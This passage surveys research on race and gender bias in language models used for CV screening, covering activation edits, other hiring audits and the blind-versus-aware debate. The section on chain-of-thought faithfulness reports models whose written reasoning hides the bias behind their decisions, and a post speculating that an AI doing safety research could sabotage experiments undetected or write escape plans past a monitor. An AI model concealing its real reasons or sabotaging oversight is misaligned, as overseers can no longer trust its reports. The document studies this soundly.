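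Fairness researchers could in turn borrow a test from Zou and colleagues, who check whether removing a direction changes a model's behaviour and whether putting it back restores the original behaviour. The test would show whether a CV screener uses the gender that a probe can read. LEACE makes such tests more trustworthy because it does less unrelated damage. It was a joint effort between Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on nullspace projection, and researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group that works on interpretability and alignment. But the test has to finish by comparing the screener's decisions about men and women in the same profession, since that is where the gap came back after an erasure that was perfect by its own definition.

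## One hiring study, reported as discrimination and as unreliable reasoning

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this kind of edit on hiring decisions. They changed the candidates' names, edited the activations of the chatbots screening the CVs, and counted who got an interview. Samuel Marks of Anthropic had earlier led the SHIFT experiment, which used gender as a stand-in for more dangerous signals, but this study was about discrimination itself. Adam Karvonen also described the results in a post on a forum that many alignment researchers read. The post was mainly about whether people can trust the reasoning a model writes down.

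The two accounts use the same data and share an author, so they are the closest available to a controlled comparison of the two readings. Both come from the alignment side, so they don't show how fairness researchers would have reported the study. Evidence of that has to come from other work on hiring.

### Adding a company to the prompt

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all racial and gender bias from a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks started from two of those tests. One used 120 real CVs of IT workers, but they dropped nine that were very long. They gave each CV names and pronouns that signalled whether the candidate was Black or White and female or male, then asked the model whether to interview the person. Everything else in the CV stayed the same, so apart from chance, any difference in interview rates came from the name and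 pronouns.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. They ranged in length from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a warning, several paragraphs long, that a hiring system might favour one group even with good intentions. The main results are averages over all four.

In this simple setting, the four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With these changes, gaps reached as much as 12 points, and Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Every significant gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

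The gaps were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had read about Meta's culture and could answer only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

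Meta praises varied backgrounds on its careers page, which might explain the direction of the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the section on diversity, the gaps stayed about the same size. The deletion was not perfect, because the remaining text still included phrases such as "Serve everyone". But a prompt about a job at Palantir in Texas also produced gaps in the same direction.

### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

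Karvonen and Marks then shifted activations to the midpoint between groups, as in the earlier three-number example, with one extra step. They computed the average activations r₊ and r₋ for two groups, such as women and men, from invented scenarios that Anthropic had written for a study of discrimination. At each layer, the edit is

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

u = d / |d|

b = ½ × (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

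v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation, and the division is number by number. This extra step, known as whitening, gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot from text to text. The last line moves any activation v to the midpoint, b. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every token and every layer.

In the earlier example, the averages were (1, 3, 2) for women and (−2, −1, 2) for men. Suppose the standard deviations are 1, 4 and 1. The difference (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 1, 0) after whitening, so u is about (0.95, 0.32, 0) and the midpoint is −0.16. The sentence at (1, 2, 3) moves to (−0.65, 1.45, 3).

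After this edit, every activation has the same projection on u, but the group averages, now (−0.95, 2.35, 2) and (−0.05, −0.35, 2), still differ. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe could still learn gender from the edited activations. Karvonen and Marks instead judged the edit by its effect on the decisions, and by that measure it worked. In the realistic settings, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

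The edit also worked on clues to race that the invented scenarios did not contain. The researchers removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap too. A college also signals prestige and region, but an edit built from race alone reduced the gap, which is Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that the models were responding to race. A comparison with random directions, like the one Elazar and colleagues used for grammar, would strengthen this argument.

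The table shows the cost. The general test is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting.

| Model | General test: before | After | Interview rate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

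Google's Gemma-3 models were the most fragile. They could no longer give valid answers when the researchers set the projection to zero, as ordinary erasure does. This is one reason the researchers set it to the midpoint instead.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups end up at a rate between their old ones, the average moves by at most half the gap. No gap in the study was larger than 15 points, even for a single instruction, so correcting bias could have raised the average by at most 7.5 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

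Karvonen and Marks recommend that companies using language models for hiring consider such edits instead of relying on prompts. They compared the edit with prompting but not with fine-tuning, as they confirmed when a reader of the post asked. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so they could try it only on the four open models.

### The same results as a problem of trust

Many alignment researchers hope to supervise models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it includes what drove the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether a model that follows the hint admits it. According to Karvonen's post, such models often admit the hint only 20% to 40% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The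 Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Models sometimes gave plausible arguments for contradictory answers when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X.

The stakes were higher in the hiring study. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. In more than 1,000 responses from settings with clear gaps between groups, they found no reasoning that mentioned race or gender as a factor. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher in one setting. Its decision changed with the name on 63 CVs, and its reasoning never mentioned this.

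In one pair, the same CV appeared once under the name Tamika Williams and once under Todd Baker. Both times, Claude noted the candidate's long military IT career and that the CV could look more polished. It judged Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but decided that the same background might not put Baker in the top tier.

In the paper, this is one finding among several, and the conclusions are limited to hiring. Karvonen opens the post with it, calling the reasoning "100% unfaithful", and describes the section on removing the bias as tangential. Karvonen draws the lesson that an AI system doing safety research could sabotage the work by choosing poor settings for an experiment or passing over a promising idea, and that its written reasoning might give no sign of this. The bias is described as favouring Black and female candidates in the paper, but as "against white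 and male candidates" in the post.

Biased hiring is very different from sabotage, as the post partly acknowledges. A model can form an impression of a CV without writing anything down, whereas a complicated plan to escape from a data centre might require written reasoning that a monitor could catch. The post also leaves open whether the model in any sense "knows" that it is biased. The transcripts would look the same whether the model had an unnoticed bias or a concealed aim, but only the concealed aim would be deception.

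The evidence is also weaker for some models than the total of 1,000 suggests. The standard prompt included an instruction not to consider race, followed by a request for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room for anything except the main qualifications. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning was much longer, so the absence of race from it is stronger evidence.

In an appendix, Karvonen and Marks describe an early attempt to detect the problem from the models' internals. They traced yes-or-no decisions to sparse autoencoder features in models that looked unbiased in the simple setting. When more of the influential features concerned race or gender, the model tended to show more bias once the prompt became realistic. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instruction would fail gave inconsistent results. They present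 the approach as a direction for research.

In a follow-up, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of CVs and found the same bias, but the models' reasoning acknowledged it much more often. They had one language model propose factors that might affect a decision, then rewrote the CVs with and without each factor and tested seven models. They counted a factor as hidden if it changed decisions but the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five models showed hidden gender bias and five showed hidden racial bias, all in favour of women and Black candidates, with effects of about 3 to 5 points.

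But in one of their tests of race, six of the seven models cited race too often for the bias to count as hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast cited it most openly, noting, for instance, that a candidate called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. The detector sometimes counted a passing mention as a reason, so these figures may overstate how often the models gave race as a reason. The finding that models never mention race therefore holds only for particular models and prompts.

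The two readings differ on another test by Arcuschin and colleagues. Better English raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 21.5 points, and English proficiency appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time. That is a good result for someone checking whether the chain of thought is faithful. A fairness researcher would ask whether a software job needs such good English and whether the requirement shuts out immigrants, since an openly stated reason can still be unfair.

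Fairness researchers have their own use for faithful reasoning. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in anonymised CVs, says explanations help people audit or contest decisions, but warns that a chain of thought may rationalise a biased decision. Someone in Todd Baker's position, told that his background was wrong for the job, would have nothing to contest unless he also saw Tamika Williams's result.

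### Did the models fail?

Readers of Karvonen's post disagreed about whether AI companies would object to the models' behavior. The post argued that the case resembles realistic misalignment because AI companies have worked hard to prevent racial and gender bias. One commenter replied that most of the public pressure on those companies concerns discrimination against women and minorities, so a model that slightly favors these groups, without its output mentioning it, might be close to ideal for public relations. The commenter did not think companies had planned this but saw little incentive for them to change it, and so doubted that the case showed a model staying biased despite its developers' efforts.

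Others thought that the companies had expected a bias towards White men, trained against it and overcorrected. On this view, the result is still a failure, since discrimination in either direction is illegal in many countries and employers care about liability. A third suggestion was that the model imitates the screening system it predicts Meta or General Motors would use, which would explain why naming a company affects the result. The research team found this plausible but could not explain why the top-10% rule raised some gaps from about 2 points to 10.

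Two of the four instructions explicitly forbade favouring disadvantaged groups. Mistral's gap averaged 11 points over the four, and no single combination in the study exceeded 15 points, so the gap under those two instructions must have averaged at least 7 points. The model therefore failed to follow the employer's instructions, even if nobody can show that it also failed to match its developers' goals.

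### Why other audits found the opposite

Less than a year earlier, the best-known audit of language models for CV screening had found strong bias against Black men. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector, to compare 554 CVs with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each description, they selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosine similarity. CVs with White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and those with Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test that compared them.

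The results depended heavily on the choice of names. To imitate the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black ones. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. An employer would see names at their natural frequencies, so the first result may be closer to practice, but the second suggests that the models were partly responding to how common a name was.

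The task also differs from that of Karvonen and Marks. An embedding model measures similarity instead of making a yes-or-no decision about a candidate, and nobody told these models to avoid discrimination. They were built on Mistral 7B and fine-tuned mainly to place related texts close together, whereas chatbots are trained further to behave as people want.

That further training is probably a large part of the explanation. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined 29 models and compared ten of them before and after it. ("Alignment" in the title means this stage of training, not the research community.) The trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. Both advantages were about five times as large as before this training. But the models had barely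 responded to qualifications before it either, and training multiplied the weight on those by between three and five. So some of the increase comes from models becoming more responsive to information about candidates in general.

Release dates support the same conclusion. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models to give a yes or no decision on fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs, with 24,024 matched pairs per model for race. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names. The trend depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, though, because it was the only 2023 model in the audit.

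A newer model can still discriminate in the older direction. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models, including a Gemma 3, rate how well a job suited a candidate. Adverts full of words such as "competitive" lowered women's ratings, and adverts that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-White candidates' ratings by more. The adverts in the gender comparison also had different job titles, so the wording may not explain all of that effect, but the adverts in the racial comparison had identical titles. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese study, also suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and the language of the advert, although most of the work it reviews finds a preference for women.

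In both this study and Karvonen and Marks's, text about the employer changed how the model treated the applicant. An audit that varies only the names can miss this effect.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) had the newest models tested so far, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, grade 572 CVs on seven criteria. It found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or rankings.

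| Audit | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Similarity of CV to job description | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests | Men ahead in 51.9%, women in 11.1% |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decisions with company details | Black candidates ahead by up to 12 points | Women ahead, usually by less |
| Gao and colleagues | Interview decisions for real job adverts | 2023 model: White ahead by 2.1 points; later models: no gap, or Black ahead by up to 3.0 | 2023 model: men ahead by 1.9 points; later models: no gap, or women ahead by up to 5.8 |
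| Wang and colleagues | Hiring decisions in 177 occupations | Black candidates chosen 8% more often | Women chosen 13% more often |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Ratings of how well a job suits a candidate | Non-White candidates lose with coded wording | Women lose with assertive wording |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | Grades on seven criteria | No significant effect | No significant effect |

### What hiring research adds

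Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts left out detailed job descriptions and most of a real hiring process. In many companies, a recruiter sees the model's recommendation before anyone gets an interview, but this review may do little to limit the damage. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of a simulated AI whose recommendations favored one race. Participants followed the AI's advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

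The study also covered only two races and two genders. Wang and colleagues found that the training that helped women and Black candidates made things worse for disabled candidates, whom models selected 6% less often than others. In the deeper layers of one open model, Olmo-3-32B, training had moved the representations of women and Black people closer to being hired and those of disabled people further from it. The model's safety training data contained less text supporting equal treatment for disabled people than for the other two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is a cause, and retraining on more balanced text could test that explanation. Editing the race and gender directions is not designed to fix the penalty for disabled candidates, and an employer who made the edit and saw the race and gender gaps close might conclude that the screener was fair.

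Legal standards use ratios as well as gaps. Under the four-fifths rule in the United States, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as initial evidence of discrimination, and the employer must then show that the criterion is job-related. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39% of candidates on average in the setting with the 10-to-11-point gap. If the groups were equal in size, it accepted about 44% of Black candidates and 34% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.76. The same gap around an average of 80% would give a ratio of 0.88, which passes. For a given gap, a more selective employer is therefore more likely to break the rule, so the top-10% instruction matters even where it leaves the gap unchanged.

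The direction of the bias matters less in law than it did on the forum, but it affects who is likely to sue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to much of the Fortune 500, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union classes such tools as high-risk. In the policy article *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out that few laws require bias audits. They want more transparency so that applicants can act when a system discriminates against them.

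Using the midpoint edit means assuming that a fair screener ignores race and gender in its decisions, which fairness researchers dispute. It also means assuming that the screener should exist, which Blodgett and colleagues would not take for granted. Wilson and Caliskan argued in 2024 for audits that lead companies to improve such systems or remove them. The results of Ul Haq and colleagues are a reason to take removal seriously even when an audit finds no discrimination. When they gave GPT-6 Luna the same CVs seven times, about 30% of the candidates with the five best average scores fell out of the top five in a typical run. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 18%. Those candidates would have lost an interview by chance, and editing a gender or race direction would not have helped them.

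## Should a model be blind to race or aware of it?

When Karvonen and Marks moved the model's representation of every candidate to the midpoint between races, they assumed that a screener decides better if it cannot tell candidates' races apart. Other researchers have published evidence that models show more prejudice when they fail to register race. Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "blind". A decision is blind to race if it would stay the same for a person of another race, while a representation is blind if no probe can recover race from it. Researchers who erase a race direction are trying to make the decision blind by making the representation blind.

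### Equal treatment and a race subspace

The simplest argument for blindness is that equally qualified applicants should get the same decision whatever their race. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) uses this standard, and anyone can test whether a model meets it by changing the name on an application. US federal law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. An employer who strengthened a screening model's representation of race might have trouble defending it in court, even if the aim was to reduce bias.

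The practical argument is that an instruction to be fair may fail on prompts nobody has tested, whereas an edit should remove the information whatever the prompt. Nguyen and Tan tried both on two small chatbots, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit invented applicants to universities or hire them for jobs, and only the name suggested the applicant's race. For N applicant profiles, the measure of bias was

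BiasScore = (100/N) × Σ σ(the four decisions on a profile)

where the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) are those for the same profile under an Asian, Black, Latino and White name, and σ is their standard deviation. The score is 0 if names never matter and 50 if every profile succeeds under two kinds of name and fails under the other two.

Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, where 0 is a perfect score. Telling it not to discriminate raised the score to 19.60, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.07. When told that the user did not support affirmative action, Gemma scored 0 because it rejected every applicant.

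Nguyen and Tan then searched the activations for a race subspace, meaning a set of directions that together carry race. They looked for one in which swapping the contents between two applicants has the same effect as swapping their names:

h′ = P⊥h(t) + Ph(s)

Here h(t) is the activation for the applicant being considered and h(s) is the activation for another applicant. P keeps only the part inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps only the part outside it. The subspace they used for Gemma had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. The swap gave the same decision as changing the name up to 85% of the time. The table shows Gemma's admission rates after different edits.

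| Edit | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Replace the race component with its average | 5.75 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Remove the race component | 2.60 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Remove 500 random dimensions | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging cut the bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Removal did better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject every applicant.

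The edit did not work reliably on new prompts. A subspace found on admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when Nguyen and Tan listed the same kind of application as bullet points instead of sentences, averaging within the subspace cut the overall admission rate from 41% to 4%. The edit transferred even less well in Llama. Karvonen and Marks got better results in larger models with an edit fitted on unrelated scenarios, so the failure isn't universal, but an employer can't assume that an edit will still work when the prompt template changes.

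A third test gave Gemma each applicant's race explicitly. The model admitted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black, 68% of Asian and 71% of Latino applicants, although applicants with White names had done best when race was only implied. Averaging within the subspace closed most of this gap, but averaging the entire layer worked about as well, so the improvement may have little to do with race. The reversal is a problem for both policies, because the same model can discriminate in opposite directions depending on whether race is stated or implied.

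### Prejudice that never mentions race

Erasing a race direction helps only if the model's prejudice depends on that direction. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) was an early sign that it may not. The researchers adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge recordings of people speaking different dialects. Without mentioning race in the prompts, they gave models tweets in African American English or Standard American English, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They then compared how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, intelligent or lazy.

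Overall, the models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded, including those from 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. A general bias against nonstandard English does not explain the negative associations, because other dialects and noisy text did not produce them strongly enough.

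The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the trials are artificial, but an employer could well run applicants' social media posts through a language model.

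Training on human feedback hid the prejudice by improving only the overt stereotypes. On a scale from −2 to 2, their favourability rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while the covert stereotypes stayed at about −1. Larger models also had less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compare this with colour-blind racism in people, who may avoid mentioning race while still holding negative beliefs about a group. They think developers remove overt prejudice because they know to look for it, and point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

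This problem persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026) tested 19 of them in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, and all 19 rated the same sentence as less professional and angrier when it was written in African American English.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse instead of helping models correct for it. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give a tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version, which reduced bias on five traits, including intelligence and politeness. In this case the developers needed to be aware of race to know which dialect to worry about, but the model only had to learn to score two versions of a sentence alike.

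### Passing the explicit tests

Hofmann and colleagues inferred prejudice from probabilities. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) instead presents a way to test chatbots that output only text. Bai, Wang and colleagues started with GPT-4 because it did so well on existing tests. When asked ambiguous questions meant to elicit stereotypes, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

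Their own test, like that of Caliskan and colleagues, comes from the Implicit Association Test. It gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two labels after each. For "black" and "white", the score is

bias = (share of "black" words that are negative) + (share of "white" words that are positive) − 1

Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In a typical response, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones. This gives a bias score of 1, the maximum, while random labelling gives about 0. Bias was weaker with names than with the words "black" and "white", and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

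They also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to give the White candidate the executive job. The bias shrank when the model judged one person at a time. This may help explain why Karvonen and Marks, who asked about one candidate at a time, found a bias in the other direction.

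Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so its word list could have influenced the decision that followed. Models may also have improved since then. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less implicit bias in some models when they reason before answering.

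Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a score of zero, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues made a similar argument about bias and meaning in 2016, but theirs concerned facts about the world rather than detecting prejudice.

### "Aligned but Blind"

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for the cause inside a model. An "aligned" model is a "base" model that has had further training. The team wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", while an explicit one asked how far it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. Other prompts concerned guilt and unpleasant traits. Bai and Hofmann are both co-authors of this paper, so these studies are less independent than they look.

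| Llama 3 70B | Unbiased level | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The training that nearly eliminated explicit bias increased implicit bias. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit score fell to 38.5%. When they told the model that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. This suggested that the aligned model was already treating the words as colours.

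To check, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and gave it a question with a blank: "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color." They replaced the activation at the blank with one recorded for "black" or "white" in an association prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Averaged over layers, this gives

race-blind score = (change in probability of "color") − (change in probability of "race")

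| Source of the activation | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in implicit prompts | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model's activations for the ambiguous words fitted race and colour about equally. The aligned model's activations for those words matched those for colours, but it clearly represented race when given a name. Sun and colleagues propose that representing race triggers the caution a model learns in training, and that reading "black" as a colour bypasses that caution.

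If so, strengthening the model's representation of race should reduce the bias. They first recorded activations for the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. In the aligned 8B model, this cut implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers cut implicit bias to 42.3%. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ's questions about race fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Fine-tuning every layer cut explicit bias to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%.

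These experiments are good evidence that strengthening a representation of race can reduce a stereotype, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. One of the fine-tuning examples stated that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, so the model may have learned about discrimination as well as about the meaning of "black". Substituting activations avoids this problem but had a smaller effect. The 8B model is also an odd choice for studying learned caution, since it gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit questions before any intervention.

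The implicit test also may not measure prejudice against people. A model that pairs "black" with "revolver" might be associating the word with the colour of guns. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That makes sense for representational harm, where the reader's interpretation matters, but less so for predicting how a model will treat a job applicant. When the test used names, which do refer to people, the aligned model scored 38.5%, below the unbiased 50%, although refusals could also have lowered the score.

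### What blindness can throw away

Telling a model to ignore race can make it ignore the person too. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. The model saw one chip itself and heard about a second from a participant whose report it could not check. It also had to estimate the participant's reliability, where one half means the report is no more informative than a coin toss. The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

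In the most extreme case, a model declined to assess participants described as Black 46% of the time and those described as White 9% of the time, treating their reports as worthless. It justified this as impartiality. If π is the share of cases in which a model declines and d is its average trust in the rest, overall trust is

(1 − π) × d + π × ½

Suppose d is 0.7 for both groups. Overall trust is then 0.61 for Black participants and 0.68 for White ones, but an audit that leaves out refusals finds no difference. In the actual experiment, models that assessed Black participants trusted them slightly more than White ones. Telling the models that the description was irrelevant made them dismiss most participants, whether or not they had been described. Scoring the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds did help. By the last round, the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five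 model set-ups that Arnold and colleagues tested this way.

Sometimes the right answer depends on the group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shop with a no-hats rule, which could forbid a baseball cap at an interview but not a hijab, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reward treating groups alike, so a model that never distinguishes between groups can do well on them.

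Their own benchmarks mix questions where groups differ with questions where they don't. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to neither sex when prompted to be fair. Prompts that encouraged awareness led models to draw more distinctions where none were justified. Some of the benchmarks' answers are open to dispute, such as which groups deserve extra effort in recruitment. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a similar overcorrection in hiring, where inclusive wording in a job advert led models to recommend White candidates less than others.

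### Removing the stereotype and keeping the knowledge

A compromise would be to let a model recognise race but stop race from affecting decisions where it is irrelevant. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this is possible in Gemma-2 9B. They had the model match names to races, which requires knowledge, and professions to races, which invites stereotypes. They then set groups of sparse autoencoder features to zero and checked both tasks. Their measure of bias is zero when the model assigns each profession equally often to the four races.

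Removing the features that most affected the model's answers about names and race cut racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2% and accuracy on names by only 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly. So the model's stereotypes and its knowledge are at least partly separate, as Veloso and Schütze also found for gender.

The result depends heavily on which features one removes. Removing those that correlated with race in the profession task reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% with little benefit, and removing only the features that both methods selected could increase racial bias by more than 95%. Even the best edit worsened stereotyping for some jobs, including janitor and carpenter, while reducing it for engineer and sheriff. Many of the influential features responded to formal or technical language rather than to race itself, which again suggests that stereotypes work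 through proxies.

The method that worked for race increased bias in education by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" regardless of the profession. Shan and Mueller measured bias in education against labour statistics and bias in race against an equal split, so they wanted the model to be accurate about education and even-handed about race. That is a reasonable choice, but someone has to make it for each use.

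### A patient's race

The question is harder in medicine because race is sometimes relevant. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or White. The most predictive one in Gemma-2 2B was active on "African American" and on mentions of gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which is more common among Black patients. It was also active on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

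When Ahsan and Wallace turned this feature up, the share of patients whom the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points. In the 9B model, turning up a similar feature raised it by 80 points. Features for White patients had little effect, and the models' explanations never mentioned race. Ahsan and Wallace interpret this as the effect of making a patient "more Black". But the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so turning it up may make the model expect violence directly, and the size of the effect is hard to attribute to race alone.

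Setting the feature to zero worked when the models invented typical patients. The share of cocaine cases described as Black fell from 88% to 46%, while a prompt warning against stereotypes lowered it to 64%. The method hardly worked with real patient notes, where removing all the identified race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. A prompt reduced bias in four of five tests, but in the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to say yes for White patients.

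Ahsan and Wallace did not want to remove race entirely, because a model might then overlook clinical facts associated with it. They distinguish between populations and individual patients. Knowing that gestational hypertension is more common among Black women is useful, but a model asked whether one woman's notes contain evidence of it should base its answer on the notes, not on her race.

### Evidence for a particular use

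Researchers have mostly tested the two policies in different ways, so their percentages can't show which is better. Sun and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of race and measured word associations and answers to questions about stereotypes, while Nguyen and Tan removed it and measured admissions and hiring decisions. For a CV screener, a direct comparison would apply both policies to the same model and the same CVs, with race signalled through names in one version and through dialect in another. It would measure refusals and overall acceptance rates as well as gaps between racial groups. If removing the representation closed the gap for names but not for dialect, that would count against relying on removal.

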